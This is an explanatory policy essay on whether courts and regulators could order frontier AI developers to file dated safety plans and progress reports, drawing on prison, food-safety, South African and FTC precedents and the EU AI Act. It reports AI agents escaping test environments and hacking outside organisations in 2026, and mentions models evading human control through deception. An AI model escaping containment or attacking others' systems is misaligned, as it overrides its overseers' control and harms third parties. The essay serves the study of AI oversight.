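# Court-ordered and regulator-ordered timetables and progress reports for AI developers' safety plans

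## What a supervisory order is and why it is now discussed for AI developers

A supervisory order from a court or regulator requires a party to make a plan, meet deadlines and report on its progress, but lets that party choose the measures. It suits problems that have built up over time and that no single act will fix, such as overcrowded prisons or a factory's pollution of a river. In 2026 it became a practical question whether such an order would also suit frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, after some of them lost control of AI systems they were testing.

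The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an order of this kind in *Brown, et al. v. Plata, et al* (2011), a case about California's prisons. A lower court had found that the State would have to reduce the number of prisoners if it could not build enough new space. The court set a limit on prisoner numbers but left State officials to work out how to meet it, and ordered the State to submit a compliance plan for approval. The Supreme Court upheld the limit as necessary to remedy a violation of the prisoners' constitutional rights.

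### The five parts

Every supervisory order is based on a legal duty, which gives the authority its power to act. In the prison case, the duty came from the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment and so requires prisons to provide basic sustenance, including adequate medical care. The duty also limits what the authority can demand, because a demand unrelated to the breach has no legal basis. When a company agrees to the terms, as in a consent order, the authority usually does not have to prove the breach first.

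The plan is the party's own written account of how it will comply with the duty. Deadlines let an outsider check whether the party is keeping to the plan. A deadline may be a calendar date or an event. For example, an AI developer might have to finish a piece of work before it starts its next training run. The party then sends the authority progress reports on what it has finished, what is late and why. After reviewing the matter, the court or regulator can approve the plan, send it back, move a deadline or impose a penalty. Sometimes an outside monitor helps by checking compliance.

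The return to the court or regulator is easy to overlook, but it probably matters most. A company can voluntarily write a plan, announce dates and publish updates, as several AI developers already do in part, but it cannot itself supply somebody with the power to reject the plan.

American courts have long experience with this kind of continuing supervision. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, at least 43 states and the District of Columbia had one or more prisons under a court order or a consent decree (an agreed court order) by the early 1980s. Many judges of that period wrote broad and detailed instructions that covered nearly every aspect of prison life. Those orders are only a partial model for the kind discussed here, because detailed instructions from a judge leave the party less to plan for itself.

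### How it differs from a ban, a standard and a fine

Suppose a factory illegally lets a chemical run into a river. An authority could respond in at least four ways.

| Response | What the authority tells the factory | Who chooses the method | What the authority has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Stop the discharge today, even if the production line has to close | No one: the activity stops | Whether the harm justifies the stoppage |
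| Technical standard | Fit this filter, or keep the chemical below this concentration | The authority if it names the filter; the factory if it names only the concentration | Which filter works, or which concentration is safe |
| Fine | Pay for the discharge so far | The factory, which may decide to pay and change nothing | What sum would alter the factory's conduct |
| Supervisory order | File a plan within 60 days for ending the discharge, carry it out by set dates and report every quarter | The factory, within limits that the authority approves | Whether the plan is credible and the reports are true |

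The right-hand column explains much of the appeal. An authority can issue a supervisory order without knowing how to end the discharge, because the order leaves that problem to the factory's engineers, who know the pipes, the chemistry and the costs. To set a technical standard, the authority needs that knowledge itself before it acts.

Ordering a plan has drawbacks. The chemical keeps entering the river until the plan works. The party that caused the trouble writes the remedy and has good reason to prefer a cheap one. An authority that could not have designed the filter may also be unable to tell a good plan from one that only sounds good, so the order reduces the problem of the authority's limited knowledge at the start but does not remove it. Authorities can lessen these drawbacks by combining tools. A judge might immediately ban the most poisonous part of the discharge, require a plan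 for the rest, and attach a periodic penalty, a sum owed for each day or month of delay.

A supervisory order also differs from a general law that requires every factory to keep a discharge plan. Such a law is a form of management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks instead of prescribing measures or results. It applies to a whole industry, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A supervisory order applies to one factory, usually after something has gone wrong there, and the factory must answer the authority by a set date.

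### What a safety plan contains

Large AI developers in California already have to publish details of how they try to prevent risks to public safety under a general law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, was the first major AI company to set out its plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In the plan it had in place at the start of 2026, Anthropic explains how it evaluates and guards against risks that include cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the AI system, and how it would respond to a safety incident.

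The reasoning behind such plans is a few years older than the law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards for frontier AI, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Because the definition includes models that only might be dangerous, much of what the paper recommended has to happen before anyone knows whether a given model is. Its examples of dangerous abilities were helping a non-expert create new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are also among Anthropic's risk categories.

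A risk category is of little use without a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must take additional steps. "Helps a non-expert to make a biological weapon" is the beginning of a threshold, but it doesn't specify how much help counts, how little the non-expert knows or how often the attempt succeeds. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that it was unclear where to draw the line and thought their own definition too imprecise for regulators to use. Each company draws the line in its own plan, so two developers can list the same risk and act on it at quite different points.

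The developer tests a model to find out which side of a threshold it falls on. The 2023 proposals call for tests of dangerous capabilities and of controllability, which is roughly how far people can direct a model and keep it within bounds. They also call for outside experts to examine the models, partly for rigour and partly to make the developer accountable to people beyond its own staff. Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, so a model may have them even if tests find none.

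A developer is supposed to choose safeguards based on test results. The options range from releasing the model without restriction to not releasing it at all. In between, the developer might train the model further to make it more likely to avoid risky instructions, and then release it. If the developer later learns something important about what the model can do, it should repeat the assessment and update the safeguards.

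Anderljung and colleagues wanted the results of the risk assessment to determine whether and how a developer releases a model. But someone has to read the results and act on them, and when a company writes its own plan, that person works for the company unless the plan or a law brings in an outsider. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that self-regulation would be enough. The options they considered included a supervisory authority with power to identify and punish failures, and a licence for releasing frontier models or even for developing them.

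Most of the steps in this scheme are tied to a model's release, but the trouble in 2026 came from models that were still in the laboratory. The 2023 paper does mention assessing risks before training begins and avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations, but it describes such practices as nascent.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing experimental models as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for others. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. By his account, OpenAI says it learned that it had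 lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Anthropic later reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. OpenAI also later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is the company's own count of incidents, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions against reading it as 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

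A plan that controls only the release of models would have done little about the events of July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments. Testers have some reason to work that way, since safeguards can hide the abilities they want to measure, but the test environment then has to contain the model, and somebody has to monitor it. The law also has a gap before release, because the European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for research, although people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Any order responding to the events of July would have to cover the period before release, which is one reason to tie its dates to training runs and tests as well as to the calendar.

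OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on its ability to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In September it also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Compared with the five parts of a supervisory order, this response is an outline of a plan. The pledges, as the Los Angeles Times reported them, have no dates, and the company itself judges whether it has kept them. A supervisory order could include much the same promises, set a deadline for each, require the company to report and have an authority read the reports.

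Whether that would be enough depends partly on why the incident happened, which the parties dispute. Bonta attributes it to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and he alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If he is right, another policy from the same company would achieve little by itself. The order would have to rely mainly on deadlines, progress reports and outside checks, perhaps with a ban on the riskiest tests until the plan is in place. In comments carried by the broadcaster KSL, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out his company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair objection to an order against one developer, because its competitors could carry on as before.

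It is a weaker objection to choosing a plan over a technical standard. If every laboratory has the problem, probably none has a proven fix that a regulator could copy into a rule. KSL also reports Bonta's point that OpenAI's own research found models harder to supervise as they become more capable. A standard that fits this year's models may not fit next year's, but a developer under a supervisory order can revise its plan and resubmit it for approval.

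### Where matters stand in December 2026

So far authorities have mostly asked for information. A coalition of 15 states has demanded it from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and the European Commission has sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Florida and California have gone further. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, as Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports. That request is closer to a conditional ban than to a demand for a plan. In November, California asked a court to order changes at OpenAI.

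As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ordered a frontier developer to file a plan with dates for controlling its models. Public accounts of the main proceedings describe demands, investigations and requests to judges, but no such order. An authority that attracts less press attention could have issued one.

The closest thing to a dated plan came from an early December meeting between Trump administration officials and six companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027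 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord.

These milestones address the July incident quite directly and come with dates, but the companies agreed to them without an order from any authority. The review that CNA describes goes to a committee of each company's own board, whereas a supervisory order would send it to a judge or regulator who could reject the plan or penalise a missed date.

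## What the order commands and what it leaves to the developer

An authority that wants a developer to keep its test agents off other companies' computers can write its order in four ways. It can specify the measure, such as running tests only on machines without a network connection. It can specify the result, by forbidding the developer to let any agent reach an outside computer, and leave the method open. It can specify the planning process, by requiring the developer to work out how an agent might escape, choose safeguards, test them and repair the ones that fail. Or it can require only a report, such as a monthly count of escapes.

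A supervisory order mainly sets a planning process and requires reporting, though it often includes elements of the other kinds of order. In the California case, for example, the limit on prisoner numbers required a specific result.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sorted general regulations in a similar way, by the stage of a firm's work that each rule acts on. Technology-based rules act on what the firm does, performance-based rules on the results, and management-based rules on how the firm plans. They counted a duty to collect and disclose information as an elementary form of management-based regulation if its purpose was to make managers pay attention to a problem. They were writing about rules for whole industries, but an authority drafting an order against one company has the same options.

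### When it makes sense to order a plan

Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether a regulator should order a result, a specific measure or a plan depends on how cheaply it can assess results, and on how similar firms are and how stable their technology is. A regulator that can assess results cheaply should usually require a result. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, it can look for one good measure and require it of all of them. The case for ordering a plan is strongest when neither condition holds, because firms then know far more than the regulator about how their conduct leads to harm.

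Food safety was one of their examples. American meat inspectors traditionally inspected carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive, and plants differ greatly in what they make and how. In 1996 the U.S. Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry companies to write their own safety plans under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The company lists what could go wrong at each stage of production and picks the points where it can remove or reduce each hazard. It sets a limit for each point, such as a cooking temperature, and decides how often to check it and what to do if the check fails. It also keeps records, which government inspectors can read.

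Frontier AI fits the condition about results fairly well. An authority can count only the escapes that somebody notices, and according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI learned of the July attack from the victim. A year without a known escape is also weak evidence that the safeguards work, just as a year without an explosion is weak evidence that a chemical plant is safe.

It is less clear that frontier developers vary enough. One of the chemical safety rules that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, whereas only a handful of developers build frontier systems, and those systems are broadly similar. But Coglianese and Lazer also counted change over time as variation, and AI technology changes unusually fast.

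The small number of developers also has an advantage, because it makes approving their plans in advance more practical. U.S. regulators did not approve fish processors' HACCP plans in advance, while their better-funded Canadian counterparts did, and Coglianese and Lazer thought a large number of sites could make advance approval too expensive. An authority supervising half a dozen developers can read every plan before it takes effect, provided it employs people who understand them.

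Such rules have had encouraging but mixed results. After HACCP began, the Department of Agriculture found roughly 10 to 60 per cent less *Salmonella* than before, depending on the product. Yet when it looked closely at 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 of them and weak planning in particular, since 42 had not completed their hazard analyses. Massachusetts, which makes companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, credited its law with part of a large fall in emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states also did better than the national average without a comparable law. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged that such figures do not separate the rules' effects from other causes.

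### Ordering the plan and ordering the work

A company can write an excellent plan and never carry it out, so the authority has to decide whether to order the company to plan, to carry out the plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer modelled the choice as two decisions by the company.

The company first decides whether to plan. If it doesn't, it can expect a penalty *P*₁. If it does, it pays the cost of planning, *C*, and learns *M*, the gain or loss it would make by carrying out the plan. If it then decides not to carry out the plan, it can expect a penalty *P*₂. A company with a plan will therefore carry it out if *M* > −*P*₂, meaning that it would make a gain or lose less than the penalty. It will plan if *E*(*M*) − *C* > −*P*₁, where *E*(*M*) is the value of *M* it expects before planning.

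When making a plan and carrying it out are both profitable, the authority need not order either. Sometimes a company would profit from carrying out a plan but would never have looked for the opportunity, and then an order to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this idea and did not oblige companies to carry out their plans. About 80 per cent of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. In what Coglianese and Lazer considered the most common case, neither step is profitable, and the authority has to enforce both. Containing AI agents is probably an example of this case. A developer has some reason to prevent escapes, which embarrass it and attract lawsuits, but much of the harm falls on others and the safeguards slow its research.

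Punishing a company only for failing to act on dangers it has found, without requiring it to plan, can discourage it from looking for them, as a numerical example from the same paper shows. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, and otherwise expects to find nothing useful. Then *E*(*M*) is $100,000, and the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a safety measure that costs the company $2 million and that the regulator will force it to adopt. *E*(*M*) falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, so the company is better off not planning, even if planning is free.

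A developer that must fix every dangerous ability it finds has a reason to avoid testing, because the fewer it finds, the shorter its plan can be. So the order has to specify which investigations the developer must carry out and set a penalty for skipping them.

### Why authorities leave the content open

Authorities leave the choice of safeguards to the developer because they usually don't know what would work, and because a judge may remedy a breach of the law but has no general authority to run a company.

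American lawyers argued for decades over the role of judges in lawsuits to reform schools, prisons, police forces and other public institutions. *Destabilization Rights* (Sabel and Simon, 2004) recounts that critics doubted whether judges knew enough to restructure an institution, and whether they had the right to do so even if they did. Appeals courts shared some of these doubts. One held in 1982 that a judge should normally direct state officials to achieve specific results and leave them to decide how.

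Sabel and Simon thought that lower courts had already found a better kind of decree. The older kind, which they called "command-and-control", was meant to put every important instruction into one document that was hard to change, and it measured compliance by whether officials followed them. In the newer kind, the parties negotiate goals and ways of measuring progress, and the institution writes plans that it can revise. It then reports its progress, ideally in a form that allows comparison with similar institutions. Everyone treats the goals as provisional, but a participant who wants to excuse a failure by criticising the standard has to propose another and accept being judged by it.

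The paper gives two examples of how this produces knowledge that no judge had at the start. In Texas, an early school test rewarded rote learning, so teachers drilled their pupils in tricks for passing it. After complaints, teachers and administrators designed a new test that put more weight on understanding concepts. In California, plaintiffs accused the Highway Patrol of racial bias in asking motorists, without good grounds for suspicion, to consent to searches. The patrol had never systematically evaluated the practice. When the negotiations forced it to, it learned that the searches produced almost no evidence or arrests, and it stopped them.

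Sabel and Simon defend letting the party that broke the law take the lead in designing the remedy. They argue that some people inside the institution often agree with the complaint and gain influence once a court has condemned the existing arrangements. That could be true of an AI developer whose safety staff have been asking for stricter controls. They also observe that public institutions often welcome a decree because it brings them money from elsewhere in government or from private donors. This applies less well to a company, which has to pay for its own compliance.

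Their evidence also has limits. They describe it as casual observation and call their optimism cautious, and later events weakened one of their examples. They mention *Plata*, the lawsuit over medical care in California's prisons, as a case in which the two sides chose to deal with each other directly. The State failed to comply with the remedy it had agreed to, and in 2005 the court appointed a receiver to take over the prisons' medical care. Years of leaving the content open ended in the limit on prisoner numbers that the Supreme Court upheld, though this one case does not discredit self-made plans in general.

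### Two South African cases

South Africa's constitution gives people rights to housing and health care that the state must realise progressively within its available resources. Judges there have had to decide how much of a government programme they can order, and one court took several approaches within two years.

In September 1998 Irene Grootboom and other residents left Wallacedene, an overcrowded shack settlement near Cape Town, and moved onto vacant land that the authorities had set aside for low-cost housing. The municipality paid to have them evicted. The eviction took place a day early, and the people who carried it out burned the residents' belongings. Many of the residents ended up on the Wallacedene sports field.

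The first order in *Grootboom and Others v Government of the Republic of South Africa* (2000) set precise terms. The parties agreed on most of them, and the Constitutional Court of South Africa made the order binding on 21 September. The municipality had to provide 20 temporary toilets and 10 temporary taps by 6 October, and 20 permanent toilets and 20 permanent taps by 15 December. The province had to pay for them and supply R200,000 for waterproofing materials, to be shared among 263 households. The two authorities had to report to the court in writing by 6 November, and the residents could reply by 17 November.

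Those dates allowed the court to learn of a failure while there was still time to correct it, because the report was due a month after the deadline for the temporary facilities and more than a month before the deadline for the permanent ones. However, the order did not require another report after 15 December. If the permanent taps had never been installed, the residents would have had to return to court to say so.

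The full judgment of the Constitutional Court of South Africa, later in 2000, dealt with housing policy as a whole and was much less exact. The court found nothing wrong with the housing programme's long-term aims. It objected that the programme, as the state applied it in the Cape Town area, had contained no relief for people in desperate need, who might wait years for a house. The court held that a reasonable part of the national housing budget had to go to such people but let the government decide the precise share. It also declined to put the Grootboom group ahead of the thousands who had stayed in Wallacedene in conditions just as bad.

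This way of judging a programme could be useful for AI. The judges did not need to know how to build houses to see that the programme lacked something. Similarly, a court could find that a developer's safety plan covers model releases but omits internal testing, without knowing how to build a secure test environment.

But the court did not set a date for filling the gap. According to ESCR-Net's *Government of the Republic of South Africa. & Ors v Grootboom*, a summary by an international network of human rights groups, the court ordered the state to "devise, fund, implement and supervise" relief for those in desperate need. The South African Human Rights Commission agreed to monitor compliance and to report if necessary. The court did not call the government back to court. Grootboom died in 2008, still living in a shack. This shows how little a general declaration may change for the people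 who asked for it, though it does not prove that the government disobeyed, since the judgment never promised her a house.

Two years later, in *Minister of Health versus Treatment Action Campaign* (2002), the Constitutional Court of South Africa dealt with a narrower problem. The drug nevirapine reduces the risk that a mother will pass HIV to her child at birth. The manufacturer had offered it to the government free for five years (Gintis, *Minister of Health v. Treatment Action Campaign*), but the government supplied it only at a limited number of pilot sites. A lower court had ordered the government to draw up a national programme and report back.

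The Constitutional Court removed the duty to report back. It kept a general duty to carry out a programme and ordered the government to lift the restriction on nevirapine without delay. The judges held that they had the power to supervise compliance but saw no need to use it, because the government had always respected the court's orders. They also left the government free to change its policy if a better treatment became available.

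In this case the court could name the single rule that stood in the way, so there was a good argument for ordering a specific measure instead of waiting for a plan. ESCR-Net's *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)* reports an estimate that the judgment saved tens of thousands of lives. It also reports that some provinces complied only after further pressure, including an application to hold officials in contempt of court.

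The campaigners could apply that pressure because anyone could see whether a clinic was supplying the drug. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer has secured its test environment, so a court that trusts a developer to comply, as the South African judges trusted their government, may have no campaigners to tell it if the developer does not. The duty to report therefore matters more in an order about AI testing than it did in the nevirapine case.

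### An order that was too vague to enforce

An order can also fail because it leaves too much open. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a U.S. appeals court struck down an FTC order because the order didn't make clear what would count as a violation.

LabMD was a small company in Georgia that tested patients' samples for cancer. File-sharing software installed on a computer in its billing department exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main U.S. consumer protection agency, decided that LabMD's data security was poor enough to be an unfair business practice. In 2016 it ordered the company to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information, with safeguards suited to the company's size and activities.

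The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law, but still cancelled the FTC's order. It reasoned that if the FTC later accused the company of disobeying, the two sides' experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed a certain safeguard. Because the order would not mention that safeguard, a judge could not find that LabMD had clearly disobeyed. The judge might then add the safeguard to the order, and the same dispute would begin over the next one. Before long the judge would be running the company's data security, a job that an open-ended order is supposed to leave to the company.

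This reasoning rests on a general requirement of U.S. law that orders be specific. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires every injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail what the party must do or stop doing, not merely refer to another document. The main purpose is fairness to the party, which must be able to tell in advance what the order requires because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt. The FTC's order was not an injunction, but the appeals court demanded similar precision because the FTC would have needed a court to enforce it.

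The decision binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. But a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, so a large AI developer could probably choose to bring its case in the circuit covering those states. A company that signs a consent order normally gives up the right to challenge it, but vague wording would still make it harder for the FTC to prove a violation.

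From 2019 the FTC wrote more detailed data security orders. It kept the general duty to run a security programme and added specific safeguards, such as yearly staff training, controls on who can see which data, monitoring for intrusions and encryption. It also asked more of the outside assessors who check compliance, and required a senior manager to certify each year that the company was complying.

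That solution is only partly available for AI. Encryption and access controls were established practice long before the FTC listed them, and an expert could confidently call a company without them careless. There is no equally settled list of safeguards for containing hundreds of AI agents that are good at breaking into computers.

The decision also complicates Sabel and Simon's advice. In the decrees they admired, the institution could revise its plan easily, and judges did not usually treat a departure from it as contempt. They intervened only when an institution was failing broadly. This encourages candour but removes much of the threat of punishment. An authority that wants to penalise a developer for missing a particular commitment must at some point define that commitment precisely, and the developer must then ask permission to change it.

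### One order drafted three ways

Suppose a court or regulator has found that a developer broke the law by letting agents escape during tests, and can order a remedy. Each of the three invented draft orders below contains a duty, a standard of adequacy and a date. The first resembles the order in *LabMD*.

> By 1 March 2027 the developer shall have a reasonable programme for keeping its models under control during training and testing. The programme is adequate if its safeguards suit the developer's size and the capabilities of its models.

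Although this draft sets a date, nobody could say on 1 March whether the developer had complied. The developer would produce its policies and an expert to testify that they were adequate. The authority would call another expert to say they were inadequate, and the judge would find nothing in the order to help decide between the two. The developer could also fairly complain, because it may have spent a great deal on safeguards without knowing whether they were the ones the authority wanted.

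An authority that has been burned by vagueness might go to the other extreme.

> From 1 March 2027 the developer shall test agents only on computers with no network connection, run no more than 50 agents in one test, and have two employees watch every test from start to finish. The developer complies if every test an inspector examines meets all three conditions.

An inspector could enforce this draft easily, but it might not make anyone safer. The developer could run 20 tests of 50 agents side by side, and two employees cannot follow 50 agents that each act faster than a person can read. The ban on networks would rule out some useful tests, such as whether an agent stays within the limits of a network it is allowed to use. If an agent escaped anyway, perhaps on a storage device that an employee carried between machines, the developer could answer that it had followed the authority's instructions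 exactly. Sabel and Simon warned that detailed instructions allow this shift of responsibility. The limit of 50 also has no visible connection to the breach, which makes it harder to defend on appeal.

A workable version is longer, because it specifies what the plan has to contain while leaving the safeguards to the developer.

> By 1 March 2027 the developer shall file a plan to prevent its models, during training and testing, from reaching any outside computer that a named employee has not approved. The plan is adequate if it lists every route out of the test environment that a model has used before, or that the developer or its outside testers have identified; gives, for each route, a safeguard, a test of that safeguard and the result that counts as a pass; names the person who can stop a test, and sets a maximum time for detecting an escape and stopping the models involved; and includes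 the findings of outside testers who have tried to get past the safeguards. By 1 April 2027 the authority will approve the plan or return it with reasons. If it approves the plan, it will issue a second order that sets out the safeguards, tests and time limits in full, with a date for each. Until the second order takes effect, the developer shall not run any test in which it switches off safeguards that it uses in its released models. The developer may later replace a safeguard if the authority agrees that the new one passes the same test.

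On 1 March an inspector can check whether the plan contains each required item. A missing item is a clear breach, much as the lack of emergency relief was a clear gap in South Africa's housing programme. Once the second order is in force, the inspector can check whether each safeguard passed its test by its deadline. The developer still decides whether to cut the network connection, filter it or build something new.

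The second order is there because of Rule 65(d). If a U.S. court told the developer only to follow its plan, the developer could object that the order described its duties by referring to another document. Copying the commitments into an order avoids that objection and fixes the text that both sides will argue about, but it also creates extra work each time the developer wants to change something. The last sentence of the draft is meant to limit that work by keeping the test constant and letting the safeguard vary.

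This version still has weaknesses. The developer proposes its own pass marks, so someone at the authority has to notice if they are too easy. The list of routes will be incomplete if the search for them is poor, and Coglianese and Lazer warned that a company has little reason to write down a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to find and that is expensive to fix. The draft includes outside testers partly for that reason. Coglianese and Lazer also thought that a regulator should get involved early when it cannot say in advance exactly what makes a plan acceptable. The approval step lets the authority do so before the commitments become final.

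### From principles to rules

The workable draft assumes that the authority knows what questions to ask but not yet what answers to require, which should change as the authority reads more plans. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar progression for the regulation of frontier AI as a whole. In the paper, a principle is a broad requirement, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure. A rule is more specific and might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that isn't sure what conduct it wants.

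They advised governments to start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. They thought the regime should probably rely more on rules over time, though some requirements could be rules from the start. An order can also mix principles and rules. It is easy to write a rule now for how quickly a developer must report an escape, but not for how it should contain a model more capable than any it has yet built.

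Schuett and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their advice and accepted that a regime with more rules might be better if those assumptions were wrong. Several look sound after the events of 2026, namely that the risks are still changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Experience with HACCP gives some reason for caution. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but Coglianese and Lazer report that those inspectors could check only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was well designed. Two large inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

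If the authority can judge plans, supervisory orders could speed up the move to rules. The authority would see a safeguard and a test in each approved plan, and the test's result some months later. If several developers found that the same isolation method kept passing its tests, the authority could require that method of everyone and stop asking for plans on that subject. It could also draw rules from the minimum standards that six companies have promised the Trump administration, though it should be wary of requiring nothing beyond the companies' own minimum.

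Regulators can also issue guidance, which is a halfway stage between a plan and a rule. U.S. food regulators published detailed guidance on what an acceptable HACCP plan would probably contain, and let companies depart from it if they could show that their own method was equally safe. Companies may come to treat such guidance as compulsory, as Coglianese and Lazer noted, and would then lose some of that flexibility. For frontier AI, that loss may be acceptable once the guidance rests on safeguards that have passed real tests, but it would not be acceptable today, when the guidance would consist largely of guesses.

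## Which authorities can order a plan from an AI developer

To issue an order like the workable draft, an authority must be able to make the developer write a plan, set dates for it, demand reports and decide whether the plan is good enough. Few authorities have all four powers. The European Commission comes close, although its procedure is roundabout. American states can make a developer publish and follow a plan, but their laws generally don't let an official reject one. A judge has all four powers, but only in a lawsuit that the developer has lost, at least provisionally, or has agreed to settle.

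### What the EU's AI Act allows

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, including American ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. Under Article 55, suppliers of the most capable models must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce risks of harm across the EU, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

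The safety plan comes from a code of practice and isn't mentioned in Article 55. Companies can sign the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories promise to write a framework for managing serious risks and to give the AI Office access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A company that refuses to sign has to convince the Commission in some other way that it is meeting the same duties, so it will probably write a similar framework.

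The Commission's enforcement powers are in Articles 91 to 93. Article 91 allows it to request a company's documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline for the reply. The Commission can't use a request to make a company adopt a new safeguard, but a well-chosen question can have some of the effect of an order to plan. For example, a company that has no method for detecting an escaped agent has a reason to develop one if it must explain its method by a certain date.

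Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. They can do this if the company's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through the interface that customers' programs use, or access to the source code. It could then judge whether the model is as safe as the developer's plan claims. But an evaluation might reveal little about the security of the test environment, which failed in July. To learn about that, the AI Office would have to question the developer, either in a formal request or in a preliminary discussion that the Act calls a structured dialogue.

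Article 93 of the Act comes closest to a power to order a plan. It allows the Commission to request that a company reduce a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that does not comply. But the Commission can request that a company reduce a large-scale risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to a serious and substantiated concern. An unsatisfactory answer from the company is not enough.

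The process is quicker if the company cooperates. During a structured dialogue, the supplier of one of the most capable models can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. For example, a developer might offer to isolate its test environment by 1 March, have outsiders attack it every quarter and send the results to the AI Office. Once the Commission accepted the offer, the developer would be under something very like a supervisory order, but with safeguards it had chosen itself.

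This procedure depends on the company making an offer, and if the offer is poor, the Commission can only refuse it and return to the slower route. When the Commission accepts an offer, it declares that it has no further grounds for action. Article 93 doesn't set dates or require progress reports, so the Commission would need to write both into its decision from the start. The Act expressly allows a fine for ignoring a requested measure but doesn't separately mention a broken commitment, so lawyers could dispute whether the Commission can fine a company for breaking one.

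### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission has held its enforcement powers over these companies since 2 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model suppliers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He did not find the August letters simple, despite their title, "Simple request for information". Suppliers of the most capable models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Commission questioned more than 30 companies in late August, according to Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*.

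In October the EU turned to escaped agents. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the AI Act's panel of scientific advisers that the first requests had gone to suppliers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the topics was security, including whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking of outside organisations. According to the article, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

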